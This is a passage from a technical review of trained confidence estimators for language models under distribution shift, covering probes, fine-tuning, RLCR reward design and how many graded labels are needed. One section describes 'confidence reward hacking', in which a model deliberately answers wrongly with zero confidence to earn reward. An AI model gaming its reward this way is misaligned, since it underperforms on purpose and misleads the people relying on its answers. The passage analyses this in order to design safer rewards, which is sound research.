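| Mistral 7B | 17 | 0.66 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 13 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.56 |

Fine-tuning improved the ranking for all three models, but the Llama result depends on only two correct programs. Calibration improved for one model and got slightly worse for the other two. With Llama-2-7B, an ECE of 0.46 means that average confidence was about 50% for programs that almost never worked.

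Kapoor and colleagues conclude that calibrated confidence can be robust to distribution shift, at least in the cases they considered. This conclusion may not extend much further. The models date from 2023, the training mix was broad, and every test except the 62 programs was about answering questions. The format and programming tests also used P(True) as the baseline, and P(True) is weak in models of this size. ProbeDrift used MSP, a harder baseline to beat, and the LoRA-based detector by Obeso and colleagues scored below it on short answers, though that test was a poor fit for the detector.

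A trained estimator can also become less trustworthy just because the language model makes more mistakes. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) describes a trained head that reads the language model's hidden state and lets answers through when their confidence is above 0.5. On familiar data, 95% of those answers were right. On six new datasets, 88% were. The language model's own accuracy fell from 81% to 65% at the same time. Suppose the head let through the same share of right answers and the same share of wrong answers as before. The odds that an accepted answer is right would then fall in proportion to the odds that any answer is right:

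$$\frac{0.95}{0.05}\times\frac{0.65/0.35}{0.81/0.19} \approx 8.3,$$

which corresponds to 89%. Nearly the whole drop is therefore what harder questions would cause even if the head worked as well as before. Its ranking also stayed ahead of the other methods. With a threshold chosen on the new answers so that 95% of accepted answers were right, it let through 20.7% of answers, while no other method managed more than 0.4%. A user wouldn't have those graded answers when setting a threshold, so the practical gain would be less certain.

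### What the fine-tuned model learns

A fine-tuned model could judge whether an answer fits the question, or it could learn which kinds of question the original model tends to get wrong. Kapoor and colleagues tested which of these happens by replacing each answer in the training set with an incorrect option, while keeping the question and the original answer's label. For example, if the original model had answered "Jupiter" and the label was "right", the training example might pair the question with "Saturn" and keep the label "right". The substituted answer carries no information about the label, so the fine-tuned model can learn only from the question.

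The estimator trained this way did about as well as the Probe trained on the real answers, but significantly worse than LoRA + Prompt trained on them. The fine-tuned model therefore learns partly to recognize difficult questions, and the rest of what it learns depends on the answer. Relying on question difficulty is a risk under distribution shift, as it was for the film-and-geography probe.

Other results suggest that little of the signal is specific to one model. Fine-tuned Mistral 7B predicted the correctness of Llama-2-7B's answers better than fine-tuned Llama-2-7B did. Classifiers on general-purpose text embeddings, which don't use the answering model's internals, did about as well as the frozen Probe. The 2025 paper *Generalized Correctness Models* describes fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on graded answers from eight language models at once, so that one estimator can judge them all.

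In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) studied how the learned signal changes with distance from the training data. They fine-tuned ten language models, including Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3.5-9B, with LoRA and a linear output layer. As with P(IK), each model predicted its accuracy before answering. The multiple-choice questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and no category appeared in both the training and test sets.

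For each question, they compared the trained confidence with two quantities. One was accuracy, the probability the original model gave to the correct option. The other was output consistency, which measures how concentrated the model's probabilities are. With M options and entropy H, it is

$$1 - \frac{H}{\log M}.$$

Suppose a model gives a wrong option 0.97 and each of three others 0.01. Its accuracy is 0.01, but its output consistency is 0.88.

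On arithmetic, where the test categories were close to the training categories, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. On medical questions about new specialties, the correlations were 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency, and the model was highly confident on many questions where it reliably chose a wrong option. When models were trained on arithmetic, their confidence followed accuracy on other arithmetic questions but consistency on science and medicine questions. Across all the test questions, the further a question was from the training data, the closer confidence came to consistency.

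Computing output consistency requires only the option probabilities, not labels. So, far from its training data, an estimator trained on up to 100,000 questions behaves much like a training-free score, and it probably also misses errors that the model repeats. This similarity may explain how fine-tuned estimators could keep a useful ranking on new subjects. However, the correlations don't rule out that the trained score finds errors better than consistency does, and the experiments cover only small models answering multiple-choice questions without reasoning.

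### Confidence trained by reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can train a model to answer and state its confidence at the same time. The model writes its reasoning, an answer and a confidence score, a program assigns a reward, and training makes highly rewarded outputs more likely. The reward is usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, which encourages overconfidence.

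Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a penalty for miscalibration. In their method, called RLCR, an answer with correctness z (1 or 0) and stated confidence q earns

$$R = z - (q - z)^2.$$

If the answer is right with probability p and the model states probability q, the expected reward is $p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2$. This is largest when q = p, where it equals p². The model therefore maximizes its expected reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating that answer's true probability of being right.

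The first term, z, is necessary because a model trained with the Brier penalty alone can gain by answering wrongly on purpose. Its best expected reward for an honest attempt is −p(1 − p), so a model that is half sure earns −0.25, but it can earn 0 by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0. Replacing the Brier penalty with log loss leaves the same problem even when z is included, because the half-sure model then earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, call this behaviour confidence reward hacking and report observing it on practical datasets. They prove that adding a Brier penalty to the correctness reward is safe only if the penalty's weight is at most 1, which is the weight in RLCR.

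Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining information from two paragraphs. They removed none, one or both of these paragraphs to make some questions much harder than others. They tested the model on six other datasets of trivia, common sense, maths and graduate-level science. In the table of results, the classifier is a second copy of Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned to judge answers from a model trained with the ordinary reward.

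| Confidence from | AUROC, HotpotQA | AUROC, six new datasets | ECE, HotpotQA | ECE, six new datasets | Brier score, six new datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR, stated | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Ordinary reward, stated | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Fine-tuned classifier | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Linear probe, last layer | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
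| Average probability of answer tokens | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

RLCR kept nearly all its ranking ability on the new datasets, while the fine-tuned classifier lost half of its advantage over chance. RLCR's calibration did not carry over, and its ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.21. Its Brier score of 0.21 is the only one in the last column that beats a constant confidence of 0.5. Damani and colleagues themselves say calibration error is often still high on new domains.

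The training-free score, average token probability, ranked answers better than RLCR on HotpotQA and slightly better than the classifier on the new datasets. It was computed after the model had reasoned to an answer, when the answer tokens are nearly certain, so it represents training-free scores poorly. The comparison did not include semantic entropy or P(True). RLCR scored its own answers, while the other methods, except the untrained model's, scored the ordinary model's answers, so the AUROCs come from different sets of answers.

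Training on maths gave a less favourable result. The classifier's AUROC was 0.78 on maths and 0.55 on five other datasets, while RLCR's was 0.67 and 0.60. Damani and colleagues also tried a short supervised warm-up on 500 examples with written analyses of uncertainty. This raised RLCR's AUROC to 0.78 on maths and 0.66 on the other datasets, but lowered the model's answer accuracy on those other datasets from 50.9% to 43.8%.

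They suggest that RLCR transfers better than a classifier because the model reasons about its uncertainty in writing, because its confidence must keep adapting as its answers improve, or because answering and judging share the same hidden states. Their ablation tests only the first explanation. Removing the written reasoning raised RLCR's ECE on the new datasets from 0.21 to 0.26. Adding it to the model trained with the ordinary reward lowered that model's ECE only from 0.46 to 0.39, so most of the benefit comes from the reward.

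The source domain matters here, as it does for probes. In *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025), reinforcement learning consistently improved confidence estimates on new domains but did not significantly improve accuracy. Training on HotpotQA helped with medical cases, but not the other way around.

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) compares supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning more directly, using a newer model. Wang, Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on maths and tested its stated confidence on eight maths datasets and eight others covering trivia, reading comprehension and general reasoning. Their supervised method, CalibSFT, trains the model to state a number halfway between its success rate on the question and the correctness of the particular answer, scored 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If the model gets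 a question right 60% of the time, the target is 0.8 for a right answer and 0.3 for a wrong one.

| Training | AUROC, maths | AUROC, other datasets | ECE, maths | ECE, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| CalibSFT only | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| RLCR only | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| CalibSFT, then ReDoubt | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.14 | 0.19 |

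Supervised fine-tuning on maths improved the ranking on maths but made it worse than the untrained model's on the other datasets. Kapoor and colleagues mostly avoided this drop, perhaps because they trained on 16 varied benchmarks. RLCR improved the ranking on both maths and the other datasets. ReDoubt, which first trains the model to answer and then trains only its confidence, did best on the other datasets when it followed CalibSFT. Reinforcement learning doesn't always help, though. C3RL, another of the five methods, scored 0.62 on the other datasets when used alone, below the untrained model. The comparison also has no score based on token probabilities, so we can't tell from it whether any of this training beats MSP on a new domain.

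Wang, Luo and colleagues trace the remaining miscalibration to the few numbers that models like to state. Before training, fewer than 5% of the confidences from three models were below 0.5, even though many answers were wrong. Reinforcement learning can only reward numbers that the model actually produces. If the model states value $c_i$ with probability $\pi_i$, the training signal for that value is

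$$\pi_i\,(u_i - J),$$

where $u_i$ is the expected reward for stating it and J is the average reward. Suppose the model is right half the time and states 0.95 in 98% of its attempts and 0.5 in the other 2%. Under the Brier penalty, 0.5 is much the better number, but its training signal is only 0.004. If the model stated the two numbers equally often, the signal would be 0.051, about 13 times as strong.

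As a result, confidence barely follows difficulty. After RLCR alone, accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard maths dataset than on an easier one, but average confidence was only 9.7% lower. CalibSFT trains on an equal number of answers for each target confidence, so that the model already uses the whole range when reinforcement learning begins. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports the same clustering, with the same few stated values given to both right and wrong answers. Its method, CREDO, takes confidence from the model's output probabilities instead of a sampled number, so training can adjust it directly.

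## How many labels close the gap, and from which domain

Most of the estimators discussed so far were trained on one set of domains and tested on a different one. But a developer can often grade some answers, and must decide how many and which ones. Published advice ranges from about 100 labels to several thousand. The domain the labels come from explains much of the disagreement, because a thousand more labels from the source domain help much less than a thousand from the target domain.

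### More labels from the source domain

More data of the same kind barely helped the ProbeDrift probes. The table gives Stacey and colleagues' full results for SAPLMA with Llama-3.1-8B, measured as PRR averaged over SciQ, TriviaQA and PubMedQA.

| Layer and number of training examples | In distribution | Leave-one-out | Several datasets, different task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle layer, 1,800 | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
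| Middle layer, 3,600 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| Middle layer, 7,200 | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Last layer, 1,800 | 0.51 | 0.17 | −0.10 |
| Last layer, 3,600 | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Last layer, 7,200 | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.09 |

Quadrupling the labels raises the middle-layer probe's leave-one-out score by 0.04, about as much as the score varies between training runs. The probe also gains 0.03 on familiar data, so its drop in score under shift barely changes. If the gain of 0.04 were real and every further quadrupling added as much, the leave-one-out probe would need more than five million labels to reach 0.59. Reading the middle layer instead of the last takes no extra work and helps more than 5,400 extra labels, since the middle-layer probe with 1,800 examples beats the last-layer probe with 7,200 in every column.

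MSP averages 0.42 on these three datasets, even though it is no better than chance on PubMedQA. The leave-one-out probe with 7,200 labels therefore still does slightly worse than MSP, which needs no labels.

More source data does help when there are fewer than about 1,000 labels. Kapoor and colleagues cut the training set for their fine-tuned estimator from 20,000 graded answers to as few as 200 and tested each version on open-ended MMLU. None of the labels came from MMLU, so they count as source labels. With about 1,000 of them, the estimator beat P(True) and the sampling baseline, and it did almost as well as with 20,000. Ranking and calibration kept improving up to 20,000 labels, but the gains shrank after about 5,000.

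This fits the ProbeDrift result, since 1,800 examples is already past the steep part of the curve. It also fits Liu and colleagues' finding that ten examples from each of 41 datasets worked about as well as 800 from each. However, the two baselines that the fine-tuned estimator beat with 1,000 labels were fairly weak, and the experiment doesn't show how many labels it would need to beat MSP.

### Labels from a related domain

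A developer who can't get labels from the target domain may be able to get some from a domain that resembles it. Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) tested the use of such labels in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*. They trained a version of BERT, a small language model from 2018, to answer questions by selecting a span of text from a passage. Their training data was SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. The model answered 81% of SQuAD questions correctly, but only 18% to 48% of the questions in five other datasets.

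Kamath and colleagues' trained estimator, which they call a calibrator, is a random forest with seven inputs: the length of the passage, the length of the answer and the five highest answer probabilities. They trained it on 1,600 graded SQuAD answers and 1,600 graded answers from one of the other five datasets. Half of the test set came from SQuAD and half from another of the five, on which neither the model nor the calibrator had been trained. They averaged the results over all 20 ways of choosing the two datasets.

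They measured coverage, the share of questions the system can answer while keeping a given accuracy on the answers it gives.

| Source of the confidence | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the chosen answer | 48% | 21% |
| The same, after also training the question-answering model on the related dataset | 52% | 23% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD only | 54% | 27% |
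| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and the related dataset | 56% | 29% |
| Average probability over 30 runs | 57% | 30% |
| Perfect ranking | 75% | 67% |

The model gets about 60% of the mixed test set right, so even with a perfect ranking it can answer at most 0.60/0.80, or 75%, of the questions at 80% accuracy.

Both calibrators learned from the same number of labels, so the comparison isolates the effect of where the labels came from. Replacing half of the SQuAD labels with labels from a related domain added 2 to 3 points of coverage, while using a calibrator trained only on SQuAD, rather than none, added more than 5. For the training-free score in the fifth row, Kamath and colleagues ran the model 30 times with random parts of the network switched off and averaged the probability of the answer. This score did about as well as the best calibrator in the table but took 30 times the computation.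 A calibrator that also used these repeated runs did better than either, with 60% and 35% coverage.

The calibrator helps because the same model probability corresponds to different accuracy in different domains. When the model gave an answer a probability of 0.6, the answer was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and about 45% of the time elsewhere. A single threshold therefore accepts too many wrong answers from the unfamiliar domain. The calibrator can lower its confidence there, partly because passage length helps identify which kind of dataset a question comes from. Without passage length as an input, coverage at 80% accuracy fell from 56% to 52%. Passage length is useful here because the test set mixes familiar and unfamiliar questions, although surface cues like it hurt probes on a new dataset.

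When Kamath and colleagues tested on only SQuAD questions or only unfamiliar ones, the calibrator's advantage over the plain probability almost vanished. Each ProbeDrift test set contains a single dataset, so it can't show the benefit a calibrator gives on mixed questions. A system that gets both ordinary and unusual questions might gain more from a trained estimator than ProbeDrift suggests.

The choice of related domain also mattered. TriviaQA labels helped most on SearchQA, and SearchQA labels helped most on TriviaQA. Both datasets use web page snippets as passages. NewsQA, the only other dataset not based on Wikipedia, helped on both TriviaQA and SearchQA. No dataset helped much on HotpotQA, probably because its questions require combining facts from several places and questions in the other datasets rarely do. This fits the idea that a correctness signal carries over between tasks that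 need the same skill.

Kamath and colleagues also gave the system 2,000 examples from the target dataset. Training the question-answering model on these examples and using its plain probability worked better than using them to train a calibrator. The area under the curve of error rate against coverage, where lower is better, was 16.4 for the model's probability and 17.9 for the calibrator. With examples from a related dataset, the calibrator did better, at 18.5 against 19.6. Part of the reason target examples favor training the model is that they make it more accurate. Training on 2,000 SearchQA examples raised its SearchQA accuracy from 18% to 60%. However, this training requires the correct answers, not just a record of which answers were right or wrong.

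### Labels from the target domain

A few hundred labels can be enough to train a useful probe if they come from the dataset where the probe will be used. Srey and colleagues varied the number of training examples for linear probes on Qwen-3-8B across their seven benchmarks. On average, AUROC reached a useful level at around 128 to 256 labels, and further labels added only modest gains. Probes on the last hidden state did well with few examples, although they have thousands of weights.

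For claims in long texts, AUROC is still rising at 256 labels. The table shows AUROCs for linear probes on Qwen-3-8B's last hidden state, trained on labelled claims from biographies. The first column is for other claims from the same set of biographies, and the second is the average over eight other sets of texts.

| Estimator | Same set of biographies | Eight other sets |
|---|---|---|
| Probe with 64 labels | 0.65 | 0.58 |
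| Probe with 128 labels | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Probe with 256 labels | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Mean token entropy, no labels | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Semantic entropy, no labels | 0.72 | 0.67 |

On the biographies, the probe does not beat mean token entropy with 64 labels. It matches semantic entropy with 128 labels and clearly beats it with 256. The standard errors in this column are about 0.02. Going from 64 to 256 labels raises the probe's score by 0.13 on the biographies but only 0.04 on the other eight sets, so roughly two-thirds of the gain on the biographies is specific to those texts.

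The answer also depends on the language model. With Gemma-3-12B, a probe with 256 labels had an AUROC of 0.74 on the biographies, against 0.69 for entropy and 0.73 for semantic entropy. With Llama-3.1-8B, the hidden-state probe scored only 0.66, against 0.76 for entropy. A probe on internal variance, which has three inputs instead of 4,096, reached 0.77 with the same 256 labels. Its lead over entropy is smaller than one standard error, so the labels gave no measurable improvement for Llama. Claims from one biography also tend to be right or wrong together, because a model that confuses two people gets many facts wrong. So 256 labelled claims probably carry less information than 256 labelled trivia answers.

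If labels are scarce, it may help to train on a few existing uncertainty scores instead of a whole hidden state. In *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026), a classifier learns to combine the scores of several uncertainty estimators from a small set of graded answers in the target domain. The tests covered four language models and nine datasets of short answers, long texts and code.

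The combined score beat the best single estimator in 30 of 32 settings, with gains from as few as 100 labels. Logistic regression on ten scores, for example, has 11 parameters to fit, whereas a linear probe on a hidden state has thousands. The best single estimator is also a demanding baseline, since a developer doesn't usually know which estimator that is. Agnimo and colleagues found that the best training-free score on one task is a poor guide to the best one on the next.

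The ensembles beat the best other estimator in 23 of 28 settings (82%) when the training and test datasets differed but came from the same domain, compared with 94% when the dataset stayed the same. These counts don't measure how large the advantage was, and a shift within one domain is small by ProbeDrift's standards. Ha and Vo also combined token probabilities with a trained classifier, and their combinations sometimes failed on new datasets, but they added only a few probabilities to hundreds or thousands of hidden-state numbers.

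Most of the ensembles' gain seems to come from sampling. Ensembles that only compared several sampled answers did nearly as well as those that used every signal, while ensembles limited to the token probabilities of one answer offered little benefit. A developer therefore needs fewer labels but has to generate extra answers to every question.

### Labels from biographies or from benchmarks

The eight other sets of texts in Srey and colleagues' experiment let us compare two sources of labels when the target has none. The 256 biography claims share the target texts' format, while the roughly 7,000 short answers from the seven benchmarks look quite different. The table gives the average AUROC on the eight sets, with a standard error of about 0.01 in most cells.

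| Estimator | Training labels | Qwen-3-8B | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last hidden state | 256 biography claims | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Last hidden state | 7,000 benchmark answers | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Lookback ratio | 256 biography claims | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Lookback ratio | 7,000 benchmark answers | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Ten largest token probabilities at every layer | 256 biography claims | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
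| Ten largest token probabilities at every layer | 7,000 benchmark answers | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Internal variance | 256 biography claims | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Internal variance | 7,000 benchmark answers | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Average of three benchmark probes | 7,000 benchmark answers | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Mean token entropy | None | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Energy | None | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
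| Semantic entropy | None | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

Energy is a training-free score computed from the logits of all possible next tokens. The average of three benchmark probes combines the lookback ratio, layer-by-layer probabilities and internal variance.

For probes on hidden states or attention, 256 labels in the target format worked at least as well as 27 times as many benchmark labels in a different format. For probes on token probabilities at every layer, the benchmark labels did better by about 0.05 to 0.07 with all three models. Token probabilities probably mean much the same thing in a trivia answer and a paragraph about a landmark, so the larger number of labels can help. Hidden states and attention change more with the format, so matching the target format matters more for them. For internal variance, the choice of labels mattered only with Qwen.

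Still, the trained probes don't consistently beat the training-free scores. The best training-free score was within 0.01 of the best probe's with Qwen and Llama, and slightly ahead with Gemma. Srey and colleagues also conclude that no class of method dominates.

Results varied widely between subjects, which the averages do not show. With Qwen, semantic entropy did best on landmarks (0.73), energy on inventions (0.74), and the benchmark probe on layer-by-layer probabilities on films (0.80). With Gemma, the hidden-state probe trained on biographies did best on books (0.68, against 0.52 for entropy), but it was close to chance on events. The next table shows, for each model, the number of sets on which the best estimator belonged to each class.

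| Class of estimator | Qwen-3-8B | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probes trained on 256 biography claims | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Probes trained on benchmarks | 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Training-free scores | 6 | 4 | 2 | 12 |

Many of these wins are smaller than the standard error on a single set, which is 0.02 to 0.06, so repeating the experiment would probably give different win counts. The standard errors are large because most claims were right. The judge rejected only 29 of Gemma's 637 claims about books, and every AUROC on that set depends on how an estimator ranked those 29. Gemma's surprising result on books is therefore weak evidence for the biography probe.

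### What a hundred target labels can buy

One hundred graded answers from a new domain are usually too few to train a new hidden-state probe, but a developer who already has an estimator from another domain can use them to fit something with fewer parameters.

Checking a score's direction, meaning whether higher values indicate right or wrong answers, takes the fewest labels. A probe on a single number, such as circular variance, can learn the wrong direction from its source dataset. With 50 graded answers, half of them right, a score whose true AUROC is 0.70 has a standard error of about 0.07, so its measured AUROC will almost always be above 0.5. This check can prevent the worst outcome, in which a system passes on the wrong answers and rejects the right ones.

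Temperature scaling fits one number, which divides the log-odds of each confidence score. Suppose an estimator typically gives answers in the new domain a confidence of 0.9, but only 75% of those answers are right. The log-odds of 0.9 are 2.20 and those of 0.75 are 1.10, so a temperature of 2 closes the gap. With 100 graded answers, the measured accuracy has a standard error of 0.043. The fitted temperature would then typically be between 1.6 and 2.5, and the corrected confidence between 0.71 and 0.79, which is imprecise but much closer to the true accuracy than 0.9.

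If the new questions are simply harder, the better repair is an offset, the b in Platt scaling. In the gated-automation study described earlier, the language model's accuracy fell from 81% on familiar data to 65% on new datasets. Assume that right answers get the same spread of scores as before, and so do wrong ones. The correct adjustment is then to add

$$b=\log\frac{0.65/0.35}{0.81/0.19}\approx -0.83$$

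to every answer's log-odds, which turns a confidence of 0.90 into 0.80. The only unknown in this formula is the model's accuracy in the new domain. If 100 graded answers put that accuracy at 60% or 70% instead of 65%, the corrected confidence is 0.76 or 0.83.

Neither repair changes the order of the answers. If a transferred probe has an AUROC of 0.55, good recalibration moves nearly all its confidences close to the model's average accuracy in the new domain. The confidences are then calibrated but almost useless for deciding which answers a person should check. An exception is a system that serves several domains, because a separate offset for each domain changes how answers from different domains rank against each other. Kamath and colleagues' calibrator achieved roughly this effect with passage length.

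Suppose a developer wants to certify that at least 95% of the answers above a threshold are right, and grades a random sample of them. If all 59 answers in the sample are right, the claim is reasonably safe, because a true accuracy of 95% would produce that result less than 5% of the time. If one answer is wrong, the developer needs 93 graded answers. Certifying 99% accuracy takes 299 answers with no errors. The graded answers must all be ones the system accepts, so if it accepts a fifth of answers, the developer has to collect about 300 to get 59 above the threshold, though only those 59 need grading. The developer also has to fix the threshold before grading, because picking the one that looks best on the same labels makes the result too optimistic.

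### Choosing between estimators

The most tempting use of 100 labels is to compare several estimators and keep the best one. A standard approximation gives the sampling error of an AUROC of A, measured on $n_R$ right answers and $n_W$ wrong ones:

$$\mathrm{SE}^2=\frac{A(1-A)+(n_R-1)(Q_1-A^2)+(n_W-1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n_R\,n_W}.$$

Here $Q_1 = A/(2-A)$ approximates the chance that two random right answers both score above one random wrong answer, and $Q_2 = 2A^2/(1+A)$ approximates the chance that one random right answer scores above two random wrong answers. For an AUROC of 0.75, $Q_1$ is 0.60 and $Q_2$ is 0.64. With 50 right and 50 wrong answers, the standard error is 0.049, so an estimator with a measured AUROC of 0.75 could plausibly have a true AUROC of 0.66 or 0.84. With 500 of each, the standard error is 0.015.

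The error also depends on the balance between right and wrong answers, and rises to 0.069 if 90 of the 100 answers are right. For Gemma's claims about books, a developer would need to grade about 1,100 claims to find 50 wrong ones.

Comparing two estimators on the same answers is somewhat easier, because an unusual sample affects both. If their measured AUROCs have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference equals the standard error of one AUROC. A difference is then clear at about twice that standard error, or 0.10 with 100 balanced labels and 0.03 with 1,000.

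Many of the AUROC differences in this field are smaller than 0.10. On Srey and colleagues' eight sets of long texts, the average AUROCs of mean token entropy, energy and semantic entropy are within 0.05 of each other for every model. A developer can't reliably identify the best of them with 100 labels, but picking the second best does little harm when the scores are that close. A hundred labels can reveal a large failure, however. With Qwen, the hidden-state probe trained on benchmarks scored 0.55 on the first set of biographies, while mean token entropy scored 0.67. A gap of that size would usually be visible with 100 balanced labels, and the developer could drop the probe.

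The labels also have to be divided between training and testing. A developer who trains a probe on all 100 labels has none left to check whether it beats MSP. An even split leaves 50 for training, too few for a hidden-state probe, and 50 for testing, which gives a standard error of about 0.07. With so few labels, it makes more sense to start from a training-free score, use the labels to check that it ranks answers better than chance, and fit an offset. Training becomes a serious option at a few hundred labels, when there are also enough for a separate test set.

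### Questions that nobody can grade

In some domains, developers can't get target labels even by spending more money. Nobody can yet grade an answer to an open research question, and experts may disagree about a difficult diagnosis or a long legal argument. Developers can only train on easier questions of the same kind, so every label comes from a source domain that differs from the target in difficulty, and usually in other ways too.

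By the offset calculation, a confidence of 0.90 that was right when the model's accuracy was 81% should fall to 0.80 if accuracy on the hard questions is 65%, and to 0.47 if it is 30%. Without graded answers, the developer doesn't know which case applies. Training on easy questions doesn't reliably teach an estimator to lower its confidence by the right amount. Even within maths, the confidence of the model that Wang, Luo and colleagues trained with RLCR barely varied with difficulty.

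The ranking may also fail if the hard questions need a skill that the easy ones don't. In an early example, Kamath and colleagues found that labels from simpler reading questions helped little on HotpotQA, whose questions combine several facts. Training-free scores avoid learning the wrong rule from easy questions, but nobody can check whether they still rank answers correctly on questions that can't be graded. These scores also miss errors that the model makes consistently, which may be common where its training text contains few correct answers.

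A developer can at least simulate this problem with questions that people can grade. One way is to sort the questions by how often the model gets them right, train the estimator only on the easiest third and test it on the hardest third. If its AUROC falls sharply between the two, there is no reason to trust it on even harder questions. Another way is to use questions that are hard to answer but easy to check, such as programming problems with a test suite or maths problems with a known final answer. Klassert's probes learned from labels of this kind. These labels are reliable even for difficult questions, but a good result may not carry over to questions that are hard to check, which may differ in more than difficulty.

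Having people grade the hard questions can make the estimator worse. A grader who can't tell a right answer from a persuasive wrong one will mark both as right, and an estimator trained on those grades learns to predict what persuades graders. Collecting more of these labels improves only that prediction.
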